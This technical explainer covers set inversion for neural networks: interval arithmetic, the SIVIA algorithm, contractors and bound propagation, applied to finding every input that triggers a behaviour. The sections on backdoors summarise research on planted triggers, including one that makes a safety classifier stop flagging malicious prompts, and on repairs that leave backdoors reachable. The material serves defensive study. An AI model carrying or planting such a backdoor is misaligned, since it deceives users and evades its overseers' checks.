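# Finding every input that triggers a model behavior: set inversion for neural networks

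## What does it mean to find every input that triggers a behavior?

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photo or the position of a car, into output numbers, which people then read as a label, an action or the next word of a text. Testing normally means picking an input and looking at the output. Set inversion starts from a set of outputs and computes every input that produces one of them. Control engineers developed methods for this in the 1990s, for jobs such as estimating a system's parameters from imprecise measurements, and researchers have since adapted the idea to neural networks. It appeals to people worried about hidden behavior in a model because, if they can write down which outputs count as misbehavior, inverting the network would give every input that causes it.

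Mathematicians call that set of inputs the preimage. Write f for the model, C for the domain (the inputs under study) and Y for the target output set, meaning the outputs that count as the behavior. The preimage of Y is then

{ x in C : f(x) in Y },

that is, every input in C whose output falls in Y. The restriction to C is easy to skip over, but it matters. "Every input" always means every input in some domain that an analyst has chosen, and a trigger outside that domain stays invisible however good the method is.

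*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A square two units on a side holds four parking lots, one in each quadrant. A network takes a position in the square and returns four scores, one per lot. Let C be the whole square and let Y contain all outputs in which lot 1 scores at least as high as the other three. The preimage is then the part of the square that the network labels "lot 1". For a well-trained network, the preimage nearly matches the first quadrant, and the network mislabels the positions where the two differ.

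### Networks and scores

Most work on preimages concerns ReLU networks. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, ·), which replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and a last round of weighted sums gives the output. In a small example from *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), the input (1, 0) gives the weighted sums (5, −1), the ReLU turns these into (5, 0), and the final sum is −5.

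The ReLUs make the network piecewise linear. Without them, the whole network would be one linear map, and inverting it would be routine algebra. With ReLUs, the network acts as a linear map within any region of the domain where every unit stays on one side of zero, but the map can change at the borders between regions. If the target output set has flat faces, its preimage is a union of flat-faced pieces, possibly a great many.

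A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the largest score. So "the network answers *stop sign*" means that the stop-sign score minus each other score is at least zero. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that an extra layer can combine these comparisons into a single margin, which is positive when the condition holds. This is why much of the theory can consider only networks with one output.

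### Existence, example, count, location

Take a network small enough to invert by hand, f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with the unit square as its domain, and let the behavior be an output of at least 0.5. An output that high requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. One can now ask four different things:

- Does any such input exist? Yes.
- Can someone show one? The point (1, 1) gives an output of 1.
- How many are there? Infinitely many, so volume has to stand in for number: they fill one eighth of the square.
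- Where are they all? In the triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1).

Given a network, a domain and a condition that describes bad outputs, a standard verification tool either returns an input that meets the condition or proves that none exists. A proof shows that the preimage is empty, but a single counterexample doesn't show how many other inputs are bad. In the tiny network above, the property under test was that the output never falls below zero on the unit square, and the input (1, 0) violates it. Marzari and colleagues checked a grid of 10,201 points and found that 8,951 of them, or 87.7%, violate the property.

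An adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong, has the same limits. It shows that bad inputs exist by providing one, but a failed search for one doesn't show whether any exist. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, describe this problem for networks that certify which states of a robot are safe, where attacks that follow the network's gradient search only near their starting point and can find no violation even when unsafe states remain elsewhere.

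Counting bad inputs also doesn't show where they are. A second network could misbehave on one eighth of the square too, but in thin strips scattered all over it, and its violation rate would match that of the first. An engineer who wants to retrain a network on its bad inputs, or block them at run time, needs to know where they lie. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) therefore moved from counting to listing whole regions. They called this task AllDNN-Verification, which is another name for the preimage problem. Deciding whether any bad input exists is already NP-complete for ReLU networks, which in practice means that no known method is fast on all of them, and listing the regions is at least as hard as counting the points in them.

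### Why a trigger is usually a region

The difference between finding one bad input and finding all of them matters most for backdoors. A backdoor is a behavior that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a language model answers "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests Quito. When the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model answers Quito. The attacker poisons the training data by adding the phrase to some examples and changing their answers to match the user's suggestion. On prompts without the phrase, the model is about as accurate as before, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

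In images, the trigger is often a small patch. A 3-by-3 color patch has nine pixels with three color values each, so 27 numbers describe it, and every possible patch is a point in a 27-dimensional box. Suppose an attacker has trained a classifier to output "airplane" whenever a certain patch appears in the corner of a photo. A ReLU network is continuous, so a small enough change to any or all of the patch's 27 numbers changes the scores only slightly. If "airplane" had the highest score by a clear margin, it still does. The original patch therefore sits inside a solid region of patches that all work on that photo. Continuity guarantees only that this region exists, but empirically it seems to extend quite far.

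Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a single 3-by-3 trigger in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. They tried to reconstruct the trigger many times from different random starts. The reconstructions varied and formed a continuous set, and many worked better than the original. The set they were looking for is the preimage of Y under f, where f maps a patch to its attack success rate (the share of images it switches to the attacker's class) and Y is all rates above some threshold.

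They also measured what a defender loses by stopping at one member. Before any repair, the planted triggers succeeded 92.3 to 99.8% of the time. Retraining the model against a single reconstructed trigger left the original with a success rate anywhere from 2.4 to 51.4%. Retraining against samples from the whole reconstructed set left 1.2 to 5.9%. A defender with one trigger in hand may have fixed the model or may have half fixed it. (The reconstructed set comes from a trained generator, so nothing proves that it is complete.)

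Other groups have found much the same. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, built new working patches without access to the original trigger or the training data, and their procedure failed on clean classifiers, which suggests that the poisoning itself opened the extra routes. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, applied two published repairs that pushed the original trigger's success down to roughly chance on CIFAR-10, and still reached the attacker's class with other patterns in 63 to 87% of cases. I̶t̶

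 is weaker evidence than the patch experiments, though, because they computed a fresh pattern for every image, and with that much freedom an ordinary adversarial example may get there too. They tried to limit this by steering the search along the internal direction in which the original trigger pushes the network.

Their results also show how easily a general search misses a backdoor. On one backdoored model, an attack that looked for any misclassification ended in the attacker's class 1.03% of the time, while the steered search ended there every time.

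Text is made of discrete symbols, so a "region" of prompts is a set of strings, and its shape is harder to guess than that of a solid volume. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small language model to flag malicious prompts and planted the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which made the model stop flagging them. RFCs are internet standards documents. References to any other RFC also worked, with 96% success on average, but citations of the same form to other standards, such as ISO, worked only 17% of the time. With a different base model, prefixes that began with a lowercase "per" worked 90% of the time and other prefixes 5%, so even the attacker could not have predicted from the planted phrase alone what else would work.

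An input can also be close in meaning to those that trigger a behavior without triggering it itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning (2026)* examines a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled at random from the model, only one was related to the subject. It asked about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have set off the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. The set of triggering inputs may also have several separate parts. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes attacks that plant multiple independent triggers in one model, so finding every string around one trigger would still miss the others.

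### Bounding the set from both sides

For most networks nobody can compute the preimage exactly, so the practical aim is to bound it between two sets that are easier to describe. An inner approximation provably lies inside the preimage, and an outer approximation provably contains it. Between them is the undecided region, where the analysis has not proved whether an input belongs to the preimage.

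The triangle from the hand-inverted network shows how this works with boxes, which are products of intervals, one for each input coordinate. In the box where both coordinates run from 0.75 to 1, the smallest possible sum is 1.5, so every point belongs to the preimage. This box is an inner approximation with an area of 1/16. Its coverage, the fraction of the preimage it contains, is one half. A point with either coordinate below 0.5 cannot reach a sum of 1.5, so the box where both coordinates run from 0.5 to 1 contains the whole triangle. The region between the two boxes, which has an area of 3/16, is undecided. Interval algorithms shrink this region automatically by cutting it into smaller boxes.

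Every input in the inner approximation triggers the behavior, and no input outside the outer approximation does. Ruling the behavior out over the whole domain therefore requires an empty outer approximation. An inner approximation can't rule it out, because inputs outside that approximation may also trigger the behavior.

Inner regions can be enormous even in high dimensions. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) took about two minutes to find a box that provably contains around 10⁵⁷³ adversarial images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They shrank a larger box until a verifier could prove that everything inside was adversarial. They had fitted the larger box only around sampled attacks, so it is not a proven outer approximation, and adversarial images may well lie outside it.

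*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verification method sound if all its counterexamples are genuine and all its proofs are valid, and complete if it produces a counterexample or a proof for any network in finite time. A sound method may still leave cases undecided, and one that always answered "undecided" would be sound but useless. A complete method always reaches an answer eventually, but it can take too long to be practical.

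Soundness also concerns the network as a mathematical object, which differs slightly from what runs on a computer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) illustrates three deployments of one theoretical network, one of which shows a malicious behavior that swaps the classes. A proof about the theoretical network may not hold for such a deployment.

### Stating the behavior as a condition on outputs

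We could use preimages to find backdoor triggers, to find hidden conditional behaviors (such as a model acting differently when its prompt mentions a certain year), and to map the regions of inputs where a model violates a policy. In each case, someone must first write the behavior as a condition on outputs, which defines the set Y whose preimage we want.

For some control systems this is straightforward. Clement and colleagues study a network that serves as a safety certificate, marking a state as safe when its output for that state is zero or less. A violation is a state marked safe that breaks the safety constraint or whose next step leaves the set of states marked safe. Both conditions are numerical inequalities, and the certificate is valid exactly when no state satisfies either.

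For a backdoored image classifier, the condition "the attacker's class wins" is also easy to write down, but it includes inputs that have nothing to do with the backdoor. If the attacker's class is "airplane", its preimage over all possible images includes every ordinary photo of an airplane that the network recognizes. To isolate the backdoor, an analyst has to restrict the domain, for instance to photos of other objects with a patch in a fixed position.

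The set of triggering inputs is harder to define for language models. In Khilar's example, the behavior is agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, but no single score in the network measures agreement. Someone has to choose a measurable stand-in, such as the probability of the word "Quito" as the answer, and the preimage is then defined by that stand-in. It would leave out inputs that lead the model to endorse the wrong answer in other words.

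## How does interval analysis invert a function?

Interval analysis computes with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers, so one calculation can cover every point in a box. This makes it possible to prove that a whole box lies inside or outside a preimage. The standard algorithm for this is SIVIA (Set Inversion Via Interval Analysis), which came out of a problem about imprecise measurements.

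### Measurements with bounded errors

Suppose an engineer has a formula for how a system behaves but doesn't know the constants in it. Usually, the engineer would measure the system a few times and look for the constants that fit best, for instance by minimizing the sum of squared errors. Jaulin and Walter (1993), in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, list several drawbacks. A search that improves the fit step by step from an initial guess may get stuck at a local optimum. If several sets of constants fit equally well, the search returns only one, with no sign that others exist. And the engineer often wants every set of constants that is acceptable given how accurate the instruments are.

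A sensor's data sheet often states a maximum error, so the true value lies within a known interval around each measurement. A vector of constants is acceptable if the formula's predictions fall inside all of these intervals. Let f map the constants to the predicted measurements, and let Y be the box formed by the measurement intervals. The set of acceptable vectors is then the preimage of Y under f. Engineers call the task of finding this set bounded-error estimation or set-membership estimation.

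*Interval Robotics*, a set of lecture slides by Jaulin, gives a small exercise of this type. A curve p₁t² + p₂t + p₃ has to take a value in [2, 3] at time 1, in [5, 6] at time 4 and in [8, 9] at time 7. The lines t + 1 and t + 2 both qualify, as does a curve that passes through 2, 6 and 8 at those times and bends slightly downward. The preimage is a solid region in the space of (p₁, p₂, p₃) that contains all three, whereas a best-fit method would return a single curve.

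Jaulin and Walter also use set inversion without measurements, to find the settings that make a linear control system stable. A classical test computes a list of numbers from the settings, and the system is stable exactly when all of them are positive. The stable settings are therefore the preimage of the set of all-positive lists. This is closer to the search for triggers, where a definition of the behavior, rather than data, determines the target output set.

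People had long tackled such problems by testing random points or a regular grid. Jaulin and Walter object that neither method is ever conclusive, because a small region can always lie undetected between the tested points.

The guarantee of set-membership estimation depends on correct error bounds, so a single faulty reading can exclude the true constants or leave the preimage empty. Rohou (2026), in *Contractor Filters*, handles this for robots that estimate their own position by assuming a maximum number of faulty readings in any run of consecutive readings. If one reading in three may be faulty, the method keeps every position that agrees with at least two of the three. In simulation, it kept the true position in every configuration tested. A particle filter, which tracks a finite sample of weighted guesses, became less reliable when the sensors had a persistent bias or when different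 places on the map looked alike.

### Arithmetic on intervals

Ramon Moore introduced interval analysis in the early 1960s. The basic rules are short:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

Squaring gets its own rule because a square can't be negative. The square of [−2, 1] is [0, 4], but the product rule applied to [−2, 1] · [−2, 1] gives [−2, 4].

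Interval analysis evaluates a formula on a box by replacing each variable with its interval and each operation with its interval version. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Interval Methods in Solving Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Prakash, Janardhanan and Sen, 2026) works through x₁(1 + x₂) on the box [1, 2] × [3, 4]. The factor 1 + x₂ becomes [4, 5], and the product becomes [4, 10]. This shows, without testing individual points, that the formula stays between 4 and 10 everywhere on the box.

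The resulting interval always contains every value the formula can take when its variables range over their intervals. *Implicit discretization of PID-like sliding-mode control with third-order output accuracy* (2026), which uses interval arithmetic to verify a controller, gives an inductive argument for this. Each variable lies in its interval, and each operation returns an interval that contains every result obtainable from numbers in its operand intervals. Every intermediate result therefore lies in its computed interval, and so does the final one.

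An inclusion function for f is a rule F that maps every box [x] to a box containing all of f's outputs on [x]. In symbols, f([x]) ⊆ F([x]), where f([x]) is the exact set of outputs. Jaulin and Walter also require F([x]) to shrink to a point as [x] does. The algorithm needs this condition to converge, but its verdicts are correct without it.

Computers round numbers, so a computed interval could narrowly miss values it should contain. Rounding every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up prevents this. *Conditional stopping guarantees for a folded parametrization of reduced Stokes vectors* (2026) does so using whole-number arithmetic. This keeps rounding in the calculation from invalidating the bound, but it doesn't cover rounding inside a deployed network.

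### The SIVIA algorithm

SIVIA needs an inclusion function F, a target output set Y, a starting box that serves as the domain, and a minimum width ε. It keeps a list of boxes to examine, which at first holds only the starting box, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a box [x] off the list and compute F([x]).
2. If F([x]) lies entirely in Y, keep [x] as proven inside.
3. If F([x]) and Y have no point in common, discard [x] as proven outside.
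4. Otherwise, if [x] is wider than ε, cut it in half across its longest side and put both halves on the list.
5. If [x] is too narrow to cut, set it aside as undecided.

The algorithm stops when the list is empty, which eventually happens because repeated halving brings every box down to width ε. Jaulin and Walter call a collection of non-overlapping boxes a subpaving. SIVIA returns an inner subpaving, made of the boxes kept in step 2, and an outer subpaving, which also includes the undecided boxes.

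Both are guaranteed, and the proof is short. Let X be the preimage of Y within the starting box.

- *The inner subpaving lies inside X.* If x is in a kept box, then f(x) is in F([x]), and F([x]) is contained in Y. So f(x) is in Y, and x belongs to X.
- *The outer subpaving contains X.* If x is in a discarded box, then f(x) is in F([x]), which has no point in common with Y, so x isn't in X. Halving a box loses no points, so every point of the starting box ends up in a kept, discarded or undecided box. The points of X are never in discarded boxes, so they are all in kept or undecided ones.

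The argument uses only the inclusion property, so even a very crude F would never misclassify a box, though it might leave the entire domain undecided.

As ε shrinks, both subpavings approach X under what Jaulin and Walter describe as a few realistic technical conditions. The inner subpaving does not approach X if X has no thickness. For example, the inputs with x₁² + x₂² exactly equal to 4 form a circle. This curve contains no box of positive width, so the inner subpaving stays empty however small ε gets. Behaviors defined by inequalities, such as one score exceeding another by some margin, usually avoid this problem.

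*Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement* (2026) applies set inversion to a statistical problem with one unknown, where each box is an interval, and bounds how far any value in an undecided box can be from satisfying the condition. If the condition's numerical score changes by at most K per unit of the unknown, every value in an undecided interval of width η misses the condition by at most Kη, plus a term for numerical error.

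*Guaranteed set computation with subpavings* (Kieffer, Jaulin and colleagues, 2000) points out that preimages are easier to compute than images. Checking whether x is in the preimage of Y takes one evaluation of f, whereas checking whether y is in the image of a set means finding out whether f(x) = y has a solution in that set, which can be hard. SIVIA only runs f forward, on boxes instead of points, so it never has to solve an equation.

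### A ring, box by box

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² and Y = [4, 9]. The preimage is the ring between the circles of radius 2 and radius 3.

For the box [−2, 1] × [4, 5], the squared coordinates lie in [0, 4] and [16, 25], so their sum lies in [16, 29]. This interval doesn't overlap [4, 9], so the whole box is outside the ring. For the box [−1, 1] × [2, √5], the squared coordinates lie in [0, 1] and [4, 5], so their sum lies in [4, 6]. This interval is within [4, 9], so the whole box is inside the ring.

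The box [1, 2] × [1, 2] gives [2, 8], which overlaps the target but also extends below it. SIVIA cuts the box in half, finds both halves undecided, and cuts each of those in half the other way. That leaves four squares:

| Box | Value of F | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 1.5] × [1, 1.5] | [2, 4.5] | undecided |
| [1, 1.5] × [1.5, 2] | [3.25, 6.25] | undecided |
| [1.5, 2] × [1, 1.5] | [3.25, 6.25] | undecided |
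| [1.5, 2] × [1.5, 2] | [4.5, 8] | inside |

One more round of cuts splits the first square into four smaller ones. Three have sums below 4 everywhere and are discarded. Only [1.25, 1.5] × [1.25, 1.5] stays undecided, because the inner circle passes through it. The same pattern holds at every scale. Large boxes are enough to classify the regions well inside or well outside the ring, and the small ones collect along the two circles.

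### When a variable appears twice

The intervals in the ring example were exact because each variable occurs only once in the formula. When a variable is repeated, the computed interval can be wider than the true range, which is called the dependency problem. For example, if x is in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as numbers that could differ.

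How the formula is written therefore matters. Here are three ways to write the same function on [0, 1], whose true range is [0, 0.25]:

- x − x² gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].
- x(1 − x) gives [0, 1] · [0, 1] = [0, 1].
- 0.25 − (x − 0.5)² gives 0.25 − [0, 0.25] = [0, 0.25].

In the last version x occurs once, and the result is exact. Repetition can make the computed interval too wide but never too narrow, so SIVIA's verdicts remain correct despite the dependency problem. But the extra width makes both tests harder to pass, so more boxes stay undecided and the algorithm has to cut them further.

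Splitting the input interval into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. If we split [0, 1] into ten equal pieces and evaluate x − x on each, every result is [−0.1, 0.1]. Prakash and colleagues quote the general theorem that, for reasonably smooth functions, the excess width shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the pieces.

### Contractors and separators

Each evaluation in SIVIA, as described above, only classifies a box as inside the preimage, outside it or undecided. A contractor extracts more information from the same arithmetic by shrinking the box without removing any point of the preimage.

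The most common type is the forward-backward contractor. In the earlier ring example, plain SIVIA can't classify the box [0, 2.5] × [0, 1] as entirely inside or entirely outside the ring.

*Forward.* The squares are [0, 6.25] and [0, 1], and the sum is [0, 7.25].

Every point of the ring has a sum in the target interval [4, 9], so any ring point in this box must have a sum in [4, 7.25].

The backward pass computes x₁² as the sum minus x₂², which puts it in [4, 7.25] − [0, 1] = [3, 7.25]. The forward pass had already limited x₁² to at most 6.25, so x₁ lies between √3 and 2.5. The same calculation for x₂ doesn't narrow its interval.

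The part of the box with x₁ below √3, about 1.73, therefore contains no point of the ring, and we can discard it without any cutting. Garajová and Mečiar (2016) describe in *Solving and Visualizing Nonlinear Set Inversion Problems* how software does this for general formulas. The software stores the formula as a tree with the variables at the leaves, computes intervals from the leaves up to the root, and then works back down using the inverse of each operation.

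*Minkowski Operations of Sets with Application to Robot Localization* (Desrochers and Jaulin, 2017) explains that a contractor for the ring yields only an outer approximation. The contractor never removes points of the ring, so it leaves a box that lies entirely inside the ring unchanged. It can also leave a box unchanged because it is too weak to shrink it, and the result doesn't show which is the case. The paper therefore pairs it with a second contractor, for the set of points outside the ring, and the pair is called a separator. Any points the second contractor removes must be inside the ring.

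The sum stays below 9 on the box [0, 2.5] × [0, 1], so any point of the box outside the ring has a sum of at most 4. This means x₁² is at most 4, and x₁ is at most 2. The contractor for the complement therefore removes everything with x₁ above 2, which proves that this part lies inside the ring. Together the two contractors leave only the strip with x₁ between 1.73 and 2 undecided, about a tenth of the box.

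Desrochers and Jaulin used separators to locate a robot on a map from six sonar readings, each accurate to within a meter. The map was an image instead of a set of equations. The computation took 127 seconds and produced 205 boxes. According to the paper, earlier methods without separators could not have given an inner approximation of the possible positions.

Running two contractors repeats much of the work. *A boundary approach for set inversion* (Jaulin, 2021) avoids this by inverting only the boundary of Y, which for the ring consists of the numbers 4 and 9. If f is continuous and defined everywhere, it maps every boundary point of the preimage to the boundary of Y. Any connected region that contains no inputs mapping to the boundary of Y therefore lies entirely inside or entirely outside the preimage. The method then determines which side each region is on by carrying inside/outside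 information backward through the formula, with almost no extra computation.

Both conditions on f are needed. For example, √(x² − 1) is undefined for x between −1 and 1, so the preimage of Y = [−2, 2] has an edge at x = 1, where the output is 0, in the middle of Y. ReLU networks satisfy both conditions because they are continuous and defined for every input.

Rohou notes that a weak contractor may keep points that aren't solutions, but it is still sound because it never removes a solution. Engineers can therefore use a faster, less tight contractor and keep this guarantee.

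### Functions that are themselves uncertain

So far we have assumed that f is fully known. In practice, parts of it, such as the position of a radio beacon or a disturbance acting on a vehicle, may be known only within limits. The preimage is then uncertain too, because some points belong to it only for some values of the unknowns.

*Thick set inversion* (Desrochers and Jaulin, 2017) illustrates this with a disk of radius 2 whose center could be anywhere in the unit square. The point (0.5, 0.5) is always in the disk because it is within distance 2 of every possible center. The point (4, 0.5) is never in the disk because it is at least 3 away from every possible center. But (2.5, 0.5) is 1.5 away from a center at (1, 0.5) and about 2.55 away from one at (0, 0), so whether it belongs depends on where the center is. The paper calls the set of such points the penumbra. A thick set is a pair of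 sets, an inner set that must lie within the true preimage and an outer set that must contain it, with the penumbra between them.

Ordinary SIVIA handles a penumbra badly. A box inside it can never pass either test, since both answers are possible, so the algorithm cuts the entire penumbra into boxes of width ε. In one experiment, Prakash and colleagues looked for the steady states of a two-variable system whose constants were known to within 5%. This uncertainty spreads each steady state into a patch, and plain bisection ended up with 235,585 tiny boxes.

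Desrochers and Jaulin add another test. If the smallest possible output falls in Y everywhere on a box and the largest possible output never does, then every point of the box belongs to the preimage for some values of the unknowns and not for others. The box therefore lies in the penumbra and needs no further cutting. In the disk example, a small box around (2.5, 0.5) passes this test immediately. The test saves time, and it also separates boxes that are undecided because f isn't known well enough from those that more computing could settle.

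The unknowns would require even more computation if the algorithm also had to cut their intervals. In *Chain of set inversion problems; Application to reachability analysis*, Desrochers and Jaulin look for the starting states from which a system reaches a target after several steps, with an unknown disturbance at each step. Treating every disturbance as an extra variable would add dimensions with each step. For a large class of functions, they instead invert one step at a time, working backward from the target, and never cut the disturbance intervals. The uncertainty still accumulates, and in their first example the penumbra grows with every step back.

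A thick function could in principle also describe a neural network whose deployed copies round slightly differently, if someone can bound the differences.

### How many boxes does it take?

If a domain has n variables, each running from 0 to 1, a uniform grid of boxes of width ε has (1/ε)ⁿ boxes. SIVIA uses fewer because it only cuts boxes down to width ε near the boundary of the preimage. Elsewhere, one of the two tests succeeds while the boxes are still larger.

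The boundary is a surface with one dimension less than the domain. In the plane it is a curve, and in ordinary space it is a sheet. A piece of this surface with sides of length ε has an (n − 1)-dimensional area of about εⁿ⁻¹ and touches only a few boxes. A boundary with total area A therefore runs through about A/εⁿ⁻¹ boxes. For a fixed preimage A is a constant, so the number of undecided boxes grows like

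(1/ε)ⁿ⁻¹.

The larger boxes that SIVIA examines along the way don't change this rate. With two or more variables, each level has at most about half as many boxes near the boundary as the next finer level, so including all the levels adds only a constant factor. Overestimation from repeated variables typically adds another constant factor because it thickens the undecided layer to a few box widths.

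Garajová and Mečiar's measurements fit the formula well. They mapped the points (x, y) with sin(x) + cos(2x) ≥ y in a square with sides of 10, using three tolerances. Halving a side of 10 until it falls below each tolerance gives final box widths of about 0.156, 0.078 and 0.0098, so the width shrank by a factor of 2 and then by a factor of 8. For n = 2, the formula predicts that the number of undecided boxes grows by the same factors. It rose from 187 to 368 to 2,914, or by factors of 1.97 and 7.9. The running time rose from about 5 seconds to 98.

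The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. If ε is one hundredth of the domain's width, the formula gives about 100 boxes for two variables, 10,000 for three and 10¹⁸ for ten. Even with ε at a tenth of the width, ten variables need about a billion boxes. Jaulin and Walter considered problems with fewer than ten parameters realistic and named the exponential growth in computing time as the algorithm's main limitation.

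The formula assumes that most of the domain is easy to decide. Prakash and colleagues give a worst-case bound for plain bisection that grows like the volume of the domain divided by εⁿ, which corresponds to a domain that is hard to decide everywhere. In their own experiment, however, quadrupling the search area raised the number of boxes processed by less than 2%, from 485,497 to 494,709, because the method quickly ruled out nearly all of the added area. The amount of computation therefore depends mostly on how much of the domain is hard to decide, and much less on how large the domain is.

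Contractors can shrink that hard part. In the same experiment, with the same tolerance, an interval version of Newton's method, which uses derivatives to contract each box, processed 103 boxes in 3 milliseconds, while bisection took 4.7 seconds. But the worst-case bounds for contractor methods are still exponential in n, which is why the classical applications have few variables, such as the two coordinates of a robot or a handful of physical constants.

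SIVIA works for any function with a computable inclusion function, and *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance* (2022) applied it to a neural classifier. But networks are difficult for SIVIA because they often have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and because every unit in a layer takes the same values from the layer before, so the dependency problem arises at each layer.

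## How can a neural network be bounded over a whole region?

To invert a neural network, SIVIA needs an inclusion function for it. The option that takes the least computation is to apply interval arithmetic one layer at a time, which machine-learning researchers call interval bound propagation (IBP). Its ranges tend to be far too wide because of the dependency problem. Linear relaxation gives tighter ranges by tracking how each unit depends on the input. For small ReLU networks, one can also compute the preimage exactly, without bounds.

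One tiny network is enough to compare all three methods. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

s = x₁ + x₂
g = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1)

On the unit square, s is never negative, so the first ReLU changes nothing. The second stays at zero until s reaches 1. The output g therefore equals s up to s = 1 and 2 − s after that, so its graph is a tent with a ridge of height 1 along the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

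Let the behavior be g ≥ 0.9. The preimage is the strip 0.9 ≤ s ≤ 1.1. It leaves out two right triangles, each with legs of 0.9 and an area of 0.405, so the strip has an area of 0.19.

### Pushing a box through the layers

Suppose the values v entering a layer lie between l and u, and the layer computes the weighted sums Wv + b. The interval for the result is centered at W(l + u)/2 + b and extends |W|(u − l)/2 to either side, where |W| is the weight matrix with its entries replaced by their absolute values. The ReLU then turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Bounding the whole network this way takes about as much computation as running it twice.

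On the box [0, 0.4]², s lies in [0, 0.8] and s − 1 lies in [−1, −0.2], so the second ReLU outputs zero. Then g lies in [0, 0.8], and the box is outside the preimage. On [0.45, 0.5]², s lies in [0.9, 1] and the second ReLU again outputs zero, so g lies in [0.9, 1] and the box is inside the preimage.

The box [0.5, 0.55]² is also inside the strip, but interval arithmetic can't prove it. On this box, s lies in [1, 1.1] and s − 1 in [0, 0.1], so the computed range for g is [1, 1.1] − 2·[0, 0.1] = [0.8, 1.1]. The true range is [0.9, 1]. The computed lower bound is too low because it combines the smallest value of the first unit, at s = 1, with the largest value of the second, at s = 1.1, and no input produces both.

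Cutting the box into quarters helps only partly, because with intervals we can prove only one quarter, [0.5, 0.525]², to be inside. However finely SIVIA cuts, the piece that touches the corner (0.55, 0.55) stays undecided, because the true minimum on that piece is exactly 0.9 and the interval bound is lower by 2w, where w is the width of the piece.

### Early attempts at inverting networks

Inverting networks with intervals is about as old an idea as SIVIA. In the 1990s many researchers wanted to translate trained networks into readable if-then rules. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* did this with validity interval analysis, which assigns an interval to every unit's activation and then tightens the intervals by working forward and backward through the network. The forward phase computes the smallest and largest activation each unit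 can have, given the intervals in the previous layer. The backward phase narrows the intervals in the earlier layer, given those in the later one. Both phases use linear programming, the standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints.

To prove the rule "every input in this box belongs to class C", the method assumes that some input in the box does not. It sets the input intervals to the box, restricts the output to values that mean "not C", and tightens the intervals. If any interval becomes empty, no such input exists and the rule holds. This procedure is a forward-backward contractor, as described in the last section, applied to a network.

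Thrun tested the method on a network that modeled a robot arm with five joints. Some joint positions would drive the arm into the table it stood on, and he wanted rules that separated these from the safe ones. A single rule with conditions on only two joints covered 17.1% of all configurations. The first 10 rules covered 30.2% on average, the first 100 covered 47.8%, and the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, but even 10,000 covered only 84.4%. The later rules covered small regions because they filled in the space near the boundary between safe and unsafe configurations, where SIVIA's boxes are also concentrated.

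Thrun also noticed that analyzing each layer of weights separately made the intervals wider than necessary, so the method could miss rules that were true. He wrote that neural networks "are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would ever be able to turn arbitrary networks into compact sets of rules.

*Reliable estimation of a neural network's domain of validity* (Adam, Karras and colleagues, 2015) later used SIVIA to invert a trained network and find the region of inputs on which it gives a confident answer for a class. The size of that region was meant to help judge how well the network generalizes without relying on a particular test set. *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance* (Adam and Likas) used the same kind of inversion to explain a classifier's decisions by identifying which input features mattered to them. These methods have the guarantees of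 interval arithmetic, but also its loose bounds.

### Linear relaxation

The trouble on [0.5, 0.55]² came from replacing s with its lower and upper bounds before its two occurrences could partly cancel. Both hidden units are active there, that is, their weighted sums are never negative and the ReLUs pass them through unchanged. So g = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s everywhere on the box. Since s runs from 1 to 1.1, g runs from 0.9 to 1, and the box is inside.

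Linear relaxation extends this to the whole network. It first needs lower and upper bounds l and u on the weighted sum z of each unit. There are three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the unit is active and its output is z.
- If u ≤ 0, the unit is inactive and its output is 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, because its ReLU passes the value through for some inputs in the box and blocks it for others.

Active and inactive units are both called stable, and they are already linear. For an unstable unit, the method traps the ReLU between two straight lines:

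αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

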